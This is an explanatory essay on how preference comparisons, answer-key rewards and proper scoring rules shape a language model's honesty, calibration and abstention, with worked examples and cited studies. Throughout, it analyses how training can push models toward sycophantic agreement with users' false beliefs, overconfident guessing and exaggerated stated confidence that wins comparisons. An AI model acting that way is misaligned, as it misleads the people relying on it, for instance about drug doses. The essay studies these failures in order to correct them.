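# When Pairwise Preferences Are the Wrong Training Signal for Truthful AI Answers

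## Honest answers and the three training signals

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This later stage, post-training, needs a signal of which answers are good, and developers have three main ways to get one. People, or other models, can choose the better of two answers. A program can check an answer against a known result. Or the model can attach a probability to its answer, and a formula can score that probability once the truth is known. All three can make a model more useful, but they reward different behavior when the model is unsure.

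### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Suppose someone asks a model whether a certain dose of a painkiller is safe with their blood-pressure tablets, and the model is 70% confident that it is. The reply "No, that dose is dangerous" would be dishonest even if it turned out to be true, because the model believes the dose is probably safe. "Yes, it is safe" wouldn't be a lie, though it could be false and it hides a 30% doubt that the person would want to know about. The reply "Probably safe, I'd put it at 70%" conveys both the belief and the doubt.

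The usual technical definitions come from *Truthful AI* (2021). A truthful system states only, or almost only, what is true, and an honest system states only what it believes. *Representation Engineering* (2023) adds that a system may state something untrue because it lacks capability or because it is dishonest, and that a test of factual accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. Better knowledge fixes a lack of capability, while dishonesty calls for a change in what training rewards.

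*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, avoids the philosophical dispute over models' "beliefs" by looking for consistency. It counts a model as believing that Paris is the capital of France if the model gives that answer when asked directly and also relies on it in related tasks. Some researchers use "honesty" more broadly, and *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects definitions that include truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing training methods, because a method can improve one of these properties while damaging another.

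A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a large set of replies, so a single reply about a painkiller can't be well or badly calibrated. An honest model can still be badly calibrated. If only half of the claims it believes with 70% confidence are true, it misleads people even though it reports its beliefs faithfully.

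Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief when that belief is wrong or unwarranted. In the same example, the model would be sycophantic if the person wrote "I'm sure that dose is dangerous, isn't it?" and it agreed against its own estimate. Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". When the model is 70% confident, abstaining avoids the risk of error but tells the person less than the model could have.

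### How a reward changes a model

Most of the training discussed here is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the answer receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the usual setup for language models is simpler than the one for games or robots, because each episode consists of one prompt and one complete answer. The whole answer normally gets a single score, so an overconfident sentence in an otherwise good answer is not scored separately.

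Left to itself, this process can carry a model a long way from fluent, sensible text. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty and maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become than it was under the starting model. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the starting model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, derives the best possible model under this objective, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the total is one. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, the better-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and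 about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. The penalty matters most when the reward is itself a learned estimate, because such an estimate is reliable only for answers resembling those it learned from, and a model that drifts far enough will write answers that the estimate scores too highly.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant that many recent experiments use. Older algorithms train a second network to predict the expected reward, and the model learns from how far its actual reward falls above or below that prediction. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers earn 1 and six earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard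 deviation is 0.43, so the two good answers get a weight of +1.73 and the six bad ones get −0.58. Training then makes answers like the good ones more likely and answers like the bad ones less likely. When all eight earn the same reward, every difference is zero, so that group's rewards don't change the model. GRPO works with any source of reward, including all three signals.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

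Comparisons became the default for good reasons. For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for success. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which clip came closer to the goal. Each choice typically took three to five seconds. With about an hour of this feedback, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they had no reward formula. They reported that in some domains people found comparing clips easier than giving numerical scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

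The same advantages apply to text. A request to explain opportunity cost has no answer key, yet most readers can tell a clear explanation from a muddled one, even if they could not have written either one. Lambert counts this gap between judging an answer and writing one among the main reasons preference data works so well.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on such choices in stages, a pattern that comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions shortly before it released ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations (about 10,000 for InstructGPT). They then sample two or more answers to each prompt in a large set (33,000 for InstructGPT), and raters mark which they prefer. These labels train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra output layer that gives any answer a single score. Training pushes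 the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's, using the Bradley-Terry assumption that a wider gap in scores means a more predictable choice. Finally, the developers run reinforcement learning on further prompts, using the reward model's score as the reward and the KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, aims for the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the odds the starting model gave them. It takes less compute and is much easier to run, and many open models have used it since 2023, including Meta's Llama 3 Instruct.

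In both methods, the label contains very little information. Some interfaces let raters mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly reduce this to which answer the rater preferred before training. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is only the better of those on offer, and all of them may be wrong. A rater who picks "Yes, it is safe" over "Probably safe, about 70%" may be responding to the brevity, the tone or the content, and may have no idea whether the dose is safe.

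### Answer keys and stated probabilities

When a question has a known answer, a program can replace the rater. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with the answer key. If the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the model gets a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. For code, the program runs a set of tests. Training samples many answers, shifts the model toward the ones that passed, and returns to the same questions, sometimes hundreds of times. Lambert and his co-workers coined the name in their work on Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. He counts OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, as the first models to use this kind of training successfully.

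The check scores the answer but not the confidence expressed in it. If the key lists the painkiller dose as safe, "certainly safe" and "I suppose it's safe" both earn 1. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) object that such a reward scores a lucky guess as highly as solid knowledge, and an abstention the same as a mistake.

Their alternative asks the model to write a probability next to its answer. Once the program has checked the answer, the reward is

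correctness − (stated probability − correctness)²,

with correctness equal to 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, an old measure from weather forecasting. A model that answers "safe, 70%" earns 0.91 if the dose is safe and −0.49 if it is not. Claiming 100% would earn 1 or −1. If the true chance really is 70%, stating 70% brings in 0.49 on average and claiming certainty only 0.40, so the exaggeration costs something. Formulas under which the true belief always gets the best expected score are known as proper scoring rules. Damani and colleagues trained with GRPO and left out the KL penalty altogether. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a proper scoring rule in another way: it has a fixed set of confidence tokens, such as "80%", and applies the rule directly as a loss on the probabilities that the model gives to them.

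Commercial models seldom learn from just one signal. The Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million preference pairs, then a short run of verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek trained R1 first with a large run of answer checking and added preference reward models in the last stage. Scored probabilities are newer. In 2025, Damani and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning for language models had still made little use of them.

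### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each asking for the maximum daily dose of a different drug. It answers five of them at 90% confidence and gets four right, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 10 points. It answers the other five at 40% confidence and gets one right, a gap of 20 points. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is half of 0.10 plus half of 0.20, or 0.15.

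Suppose the model gives the same ten answers but states 50% confidence in each. Five of the ten are right, so confidence equals accuracy and the ECE is a perfect 0. But the confidence numbers no longer help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

Researchers therefore report two other measures alongside it. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For an answer given at 90%, that squared difference is 0.81 if the answer is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

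| Confidence attached to the same ten answers | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 40% on five | 0.15 | 0.185 | 0.80 |
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five, 20% on five | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The Brier score and AUROC both reveal the problem with a uniform 50%. But AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, so it is the same for the first and last rows, though only the last gives probabilities that a patient could take at face value. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) caution that the value of ECE changes with the choice of groups, which papers rarely justify. Ten answers would be far too few for a real estimate.

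### Token probabilities and verbalized confidence

All these measures need a confidence figure, which can be obtained from a language model in more than one way. The model computes a probability for every token it writes, and researchers with access to these probabilities can combine them into one for the whole answer. The model can also state its confidence in its answer, as in "I'm 80% sure", which researchers call verbalized confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list behavior as a third kind of evidence, meaning hedges, refusals and expressions of doubt. People using a chatbot ordinarily see only its text, so a study that finds damage to token probabilities has measured something most users never see. The confidence expressed in the text may be more or less damaged.

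Verbalized confidence and token probability can disagree even about identical answers. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a test of seven models on multiple-choice questions, verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.561 in African languages, against 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. Earlier comparisons conflicted on which measure is better calibrated, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one likely reason. Across five open models and four question sets, they kept each answer and its verbalized confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Using the original prompt also raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.568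 to 0.757, above the 0.702 for verbalized confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change clearly reversed which measure had the lower ECE.

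## What a choice between two answers reveals about belief

A preference label records only which answer the rater preferred. Short calculations, which need no data on how real raters behave, show how much information about uncertainty remains when training turns these labels into scores.

### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B), it sets

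chance that a rater prefers A = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The training loss for each pair is −log σ(chosen score − rejected score), which falls as the chosen answer's lead grows. If raters prefer A with frequency f, the score gap that matches this frequency is the log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)). *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) restates the standard result that minimizing this loss recovers exactly those log-odds, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model.

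The formula uses only the differences between scores. Zhao proves that adding any constant to all the scores on one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine a zero point. Five wrong answers to one question could get the same scores as five right answers to another. This does no harm within a prompt, because a constant shared by all the answers cancels when the KL-penalized solution rescales their probabilities, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average score.

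The harm arises because the gaps measure how often raters choose an answer, not how much is at stake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives two cases in which nearly every rater would choose the same answer. In the first, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. The learned gap is the same in both cases because the choice frequencies are the same.

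Preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers, so they don't show how often people would prefer one to the other. The reward model has to estimate that frequency from similar pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the classical theory, developed for players who compete in contests, doesn't directly apply to a single network that scores every prompt and answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes a related limit, that scores are comparable only between answers connected by similar comparisons in the training data.

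### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose raters compare three replies to a question about a drug dose, two at a time: the right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". They prefer the right answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, and "I don't know" to the wrong answer 70% of the time. These percentages are invented, and what follows is derived from them using the Bradley-Terry formula.

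Set the score of "I don't know" at zero. The right answer then scores ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and the wrong one scores −ln(0.70/0.30) = −0.85. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p × 2.94 − (1 − p) × 0.85

from answering, and zero from abstaining. Answering pays whenever p exceeds 0.85/(2.94 + 0.85), or about 22%. Near that threshold almost four in five guesses are wrong, and the reward still favors them. The effect works through averages. Over many questions on which the model is about equally unsure, its guesses collect more reward than its abstentions, so training makes it guess on questions of that kind.

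The threshold depends heavily on how well raters spot errors. The next table keeps the 95% fixed and varies the other figure.

| How often raters prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Guessing pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −4.60 | 61% |
| 95% | −2.94 | 50% |
| 90% | −2.20 | 43% |
| 70% | −0.85 | 22% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | +0.85 | no threshold: guessing always pays |
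| 5% | +2.94 | no threshold: guessing always pays |

The last row describes raters who can't spot errors at all, so right and wrong answers both beat "I don't know" 95% of the time. Both therefore get the same score, 2.94 higher than abstaining.

Even the threshold in the top row may be too low for the question. Someone who considers a wrong dose ten times as bad as a right one is good would want an answer only when the model is more than 10/11, or 91%, likely to be right. For the learned reward to set that threshold, a wrong answer would have to score −29.4, which means raters would prefer it to "I don't know" only once in about six trillion comparisons. Better judgment by raters can also make the model less cautious. If they become better at recognizing right answers and prefer them to "I don't know" 99% of the time, but still prefer "I don't know" to wrong answers only 70% of the time,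 the threshold drops from 22% to 16%.

### Order without size

Suppose each reply states the probability that its answer is right, and the raters know the truth. If two replies give the same answer with different probabilities, the raters prefer the higher probability when the answer is right and the lower one when it is wrong. These labels are perfect, but they don't determine how confident the model should be.

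Two scoring formulas are enough to show it: the Brier score, and a linear score that penalizes the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome instead of its square. Whichever reply is closer to the outcome does better under both, so both formulas produce exactly the same labels on every pair. Yet they call for different behavior. Take an answer with a 70% chance of being right:

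| Stated probability | Expected squared penalty | Expected linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The squared penalty is lowest at the true 70%, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The linear penalty keeps falling until 100%. For a stated probability q and a true chance p, it equals p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is a straight line in q, so it is lowest at 100% if p is above one half and at 0% if p is below. A model that learned the linear score would always claim certainty, and no one could tell from these labels, however many there were, that the raters had the Brier score in mind.

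When raters unanimously prefer one answer to another, the log-odds of that preference are infinite, so the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores widens. The size of the gap then depends on the network, any penalty on large scores and when the developers stop training.

### Pairs made from a proper score

Pairwise labels aren't guaranteed to reward honesty even if the Brier score of each reply is computed once the outcome is known and the reply with the better score is labeled the winner. Reporting the probability one actually believes gives the best expected Brier score, but not necessarily the best chance of winning the comparison.

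If an answer is again right 70% of the time, a reply that claims 100% confidence beats one that claims 70% whenever the answer is right, with a penalty of 0 against 0.09. It loses whenever the answer is wrong, with a penalty of 1 against 0.49. The confident reply therefore wins 70% of the comparisons, and Bradley-Terry training gives it a reward about 0.85 higher on average. But the honest reply has the lower average penalty, 0.21 against 0.30, because the confident reply wins by 0.09 and loses by 0.51, and the labels don't record these margins. Of any two stated probabilities, the higher one wins whenever the answer is right, so if the answer is more likely right than wrong, any exaggerated probability beats the honest one in most comparisons.

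People who run forecasting contests have long known about this problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes the chance is 90%. If both report honestly and the better score takes the prize, the first forecaster wins only when the event doesn't happen, which by her own estimate is 20% of the time. If she instead reports a number above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she expects 80% of the time. The paper also quotes the winner of a 2017 contest on predicting college basketball games, who had modeled his competitors' likely entries and searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. A language model can learn to exaggerate without any such planning, because training makes winning replies more likely and the exaggerated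 replies win.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a winner makes honesty strictly the best policy. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on the difference in scores. With two entrants, that chance can be one half plus half the difference. In the example above, the reply claiming 100% would then win 54.5% of the time when the answer is right and 24.5% when it is wrong, or 45.5% overall, so the honest reply would again be more likely to win. The lottery restores information about margins that a single yes-or-no label discards, and judging answers in batches does too. If each side gives ten answers with independent outcomes and the better total score wins, the side that always claims 100% needs at least nine right to win, which happens 15% of the time.

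Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) ran an experiment close to this derivation in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*. They had two 14-billion-parameter models write two forecasts for each of about 9,400 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, labeled the forecast closer to the outcome as the winner, trained with DPO, and tested on 2,300 later questions. One of the models, Phi-4, improved its mean Brier score from 0.221 to 0.200, while a control trained on randomly labeled pairs reached 0.214. The share of Phi-4's forecasts with a very good score (below 0.05) rose from 21% to 36%, but the share with a very bad score (above 0.5) also rose, from 7.3% to 8.9%.

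The increase in forecasts at both extremes is expected from the arithmetic, but the average still improved. Comparisons with known outcomes do contain information about which side is right, and a model whose forecasts start too close to the middle improves when training pushes them outward. Turtel and colleagues report no separate measure of calibration, so it isn't clear how much of the wider spread was overconfidence. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains directly on the Brier score, without pairs. Its best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, had an ECE of 0.062 on held-out Polymarket questions.

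### How training amplifies agreement

The same log-odds can turn raters' mild preference for replies that agree with the user into a strong tendency in the model to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens when a prompt contains a false belief. For example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. Each reply gets a value A, which is 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it.

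They first take the reward r as given and ask what optimizing it does. For the best possible model under the KL-penalized objective, they prove that

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β),

with the covariance and the average both taken over replies from the starting model. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with high exponential weight. If a share p of the starting model's replies agree, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average weight between agreeing and correcting replies. When optimization is weak, meaning that β is large, the whole expression reduces to roughly

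p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β.

The difference in average rewards is the mean reward gap, and its sign gives the direction in which the model starts to move.

The factor p(1 − p) explains why a model that is sure of its answer barely moves. If almost none of its replies agree with the false belief, training has almost nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues write that this "effectively eliminates the amplification effect", but strong optimization can overcome it. Suppose every agreeing reply scores half a point more than every correcting one. The formula then gives these rates of agreement after training:

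| Rate of agreement before training | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 13% |

Strong optimization can also reduce agreement where weak optimization increases it, because exponential weights favor rare replies with very high scores. This happens, for example, if every agreeing reply scores 1, while one correction in a hundred scores 10 and the rest score 0.

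The reward gap can be traced to the raters' choices, but only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting reply bear on it. Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs. Their bias statistic is the average, over mixed pairs, of the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, this statistic equals the mean reward gap, so raters who choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time on every mixed pair produce a gap of 0.41. If the model is only approximately correct, the gap still favors agreement as long as the bias statistic is large enough relative to the error. For example, when all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is three percentage points, a bias statistic above 0.33 is large enough.

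Because the statistic averages log-odds and not votes, a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences, and a majority for agreement isn't enough to make the reward favor it. For example, if 90% of agreeing replies are each chosen over a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are blatant flattery chosen only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favors correction.

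Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favor replies that agree with the user. A rater may find the agreeing reply more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as happens when users rate their own chats.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model did, this produces the one closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF result. The penalty for a prompt is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two average weights, or zero if the ratio is below one. In the half-point example, it is exactly half a point. The penalty stops training from adding to sycophancy, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy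 the starting model already had. It also needs a detector of agreement that stays accurate when a model is optimized against it, and someone has to know which prompts contain a false belief, which the comparisons don't show.

To see how often the reward gap arises in practice, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions from existing benchmarks. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first reply and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 128 replies, instructing the model to endorse the user's view in half and correct it in the other half. They scored the replies with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the average reward was higher for the replies that agreed with the user.

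They then tested whether the gap predicts behavior, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The reward still favored the correction on 60–70% of the prompts, and some of the measured tilt may come from style. The two sets of replies came from different instructions, and the reward models may have scored the agreeing set higher for its more encouraging tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt had a factual answer, since one of their examples asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. They measured reward models' scores rather than raters' votes,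 so the link from the bias statistic to the reward gap depends on the proof. They also didn't train a model with the penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, and leave open whether their version preserves the other benefits of preference training.

### Are the raters at fault, or the format?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from the preferences, not from a failure of reward modeling. One could therefore defend comparisons in general by arguing that raters reward confident guesses and agreeable errors because they don't know any better, and that raters with more time, expertise or tools would produce labels that favor true answers.

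*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the true difference in quality multiplied by the attention the rater gives to it, plus a term for habits such as a liking for familiar formats. An even split of votes can then mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that few raters notice. Bradley-Terry training treats both cases as a small difference in quality. Collecting more votes of the same kind cannot tell these cases apart, because every combination of quality, attention and habit that yields the same log-odds fits the data equally well. Checking whether raters agree may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, which such checks miss.

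Uneven attention can even reverse the ranking of two answers. In one of Xing's examples, answer A is best, B is second and C is worst. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%, because C's faults are easy to see next to B but hard to see next to A. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rank B first. The scores can match the votes exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, which they don't here.

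Xing looked for such loops in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The excess is statistically clear but small, and forcing the votes onto a single scale lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. Pooling different prompts and different people can also create loops, so we can't conclude from these votes that inattention was the cause.

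The derivations support part of the reply. Better information about errors raises the guessing threshold from 22% to 61%, and raters who recognize false beliefs would shrink the reward gap behind sycophancy. But the raters in the linear-versus-Brier example already knew the truth, and the formula that favored a claim of 100% over one of 70% already took it into account, so more knowledge of outcomes would change neither result. A rater who knew that the evidence supports 70%, and judged the answer against that figure instead of the outcome, would prefer the honest answer every time. However, that rater would already need the calibrated probability that the training is supposed to teach.

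Whitfill and Slocum prove a broader version of the case against pairwise preferences. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Even with perfectly informed raters, their preference datasets are identical, so any training method that uses only the datasets must choose the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model.

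Whitfill and Slocum's alternative asks raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. In a small test where raters could also judge whole models, training on the payments selected the model they preferred 90% of the time, against 83% for DPO on plain choices. In a full training run, the payment-trained model did slightly better than DPO on pairs that differed in substance (47% against 45%) and worse on pairs that differed in style (56% against 67%). The payments were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum didn't measure calibration. Unlike a plain choice, a price records how much an error matters, but a rater who misses an error in a drug dose won't offer anything to fix it.

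## What answer checking and scoring rules reward in theory

Scoring answers against a key replaces the rater's judgment, so training no longer rewards errors that raters fail to notice. Whether the model then expresses doubt depends on the points given for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer.

### One point for a right answer

Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so guessing earns more on average whenever p is above zero. The threshold for guessing is therefore always 0%, whereas with preference comparisons it depended on how well raters spotted errors and was 22% in one worked example.

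*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proves that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes. There are finitely many plausible answers and the answer key accepts at least one of them, so at least one must have some chance of being right. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday would therefore maximize its expected score by naming a date, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

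GRPO converts these rewards into advantages, which set how strongly training encourages or discourages each reply. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times, with one right guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions. The average reward is 0.125, so the right guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven replies gets −0.38. Training discourages each abstention as much as each wrong guess. The advantages sum to +1.13 for the five guesses and −1.13 for the three abstentions.

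The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence. If the model writes a probability after its answer, the expected reward is p whatever that number is, so the average training signal on the number is zero. The number can drift as training changes the weights for other reasons, and the reward won't correct it.

Benchmarks create the same incentive even when nobody trains on them, because developers use the scores to choose between models and methods. An earlier version of *Why language models hallucinate* reviewed ten influential benchmarks, nine of which graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

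### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and his co-authors propose a correction that some school exams have long used: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain, and at 75% the two choices are equal. Thresholds of 50% and 90% need penalties of 1 and 9. Giving 0.75 points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentive, because it only shifts and rescales the scores.

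The 91% threshold for drug doses, which raters' choices could hardly express, needs only a penalty of 10.

Penalizing errors is an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add a newer one, which is to state the penalty in the prompt. They call this an open rubric. The harm an error does depends on the situation. For example, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best when it is high and a bold model scores best when it is low. If the penalty is stated, the same model can do best at every penalty level by answering only when it is confident enough for that level. *Why language models hallucinate* calls this behavioral calibration, and an evaluator can test for it without asking the model for a probability.

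Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive with four commercial models on 4,326 short factual questions. They had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under plain accuracy, this precaution lowered every model's score, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated a one-point penalty for errors, the precaution raised every score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty doesn't help much if the model misjudges its own chance of being right.

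### Why pretrained models make errors

The penalty matters partly because models often have false answers to give. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads models to produce errors even when the training text contains none. Their proof uses a language model as a fact checker that classifies a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff, and as invalid otherwise. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the checker's misclassification rate on an equal mix of true statements and random, plausible errors. If nothing in the training text distinguishes a true birthday from 364 false ones, the checker must often misclassify birthdays, and the model must therefore often generate false ones.

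If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same reasoning applies to other arbitrary facts of this kind. The share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be one that never appeared. This estimate is due to Alan Turing. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

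The result applies to models whose token probabilities are roughly calibrated, as pretraining tends to make them. A calibrated model can still write falsehoods. If it has no information about a person's birthday, it may correctly give each date a probability of 1/365 but still state one date with no sign of doubt. Errors aren't inevitable after further training, because a model can learn to abstain. A system that answers only from a fixed list and outputs "I don't know" for everything else would make no errors.

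### Scores that reward the true probability

Under a penalty with a threshold of 75%, an answer shows that the model is more than 75% sure, but not whether it is 76% or 99% sure. Finding out how sure it is requires scoring the probabilities it states, a method that meteorologists developed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described forecasters at the US Weather Bureau who were tempted to predict something other than what they expected because the scoring system rewarded it. He wanted a system that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". His formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it gives twice the value of the one-sided version that researchers use for language models.

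Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a probability q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the stated probability, and the first is zero only when q equals p. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when the stated probability is the true one, and any other number raises it by the square of the difference between the two.

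The logarithmic score gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, with higher scores better. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which changes with q at the rate p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). This rate is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the best report is again q = p. The two scores differ in how much a misstatement costs. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right:

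| Stated probability | Expected loss from misstating, Brier | Expected loss from misstating, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.09 | infinite |

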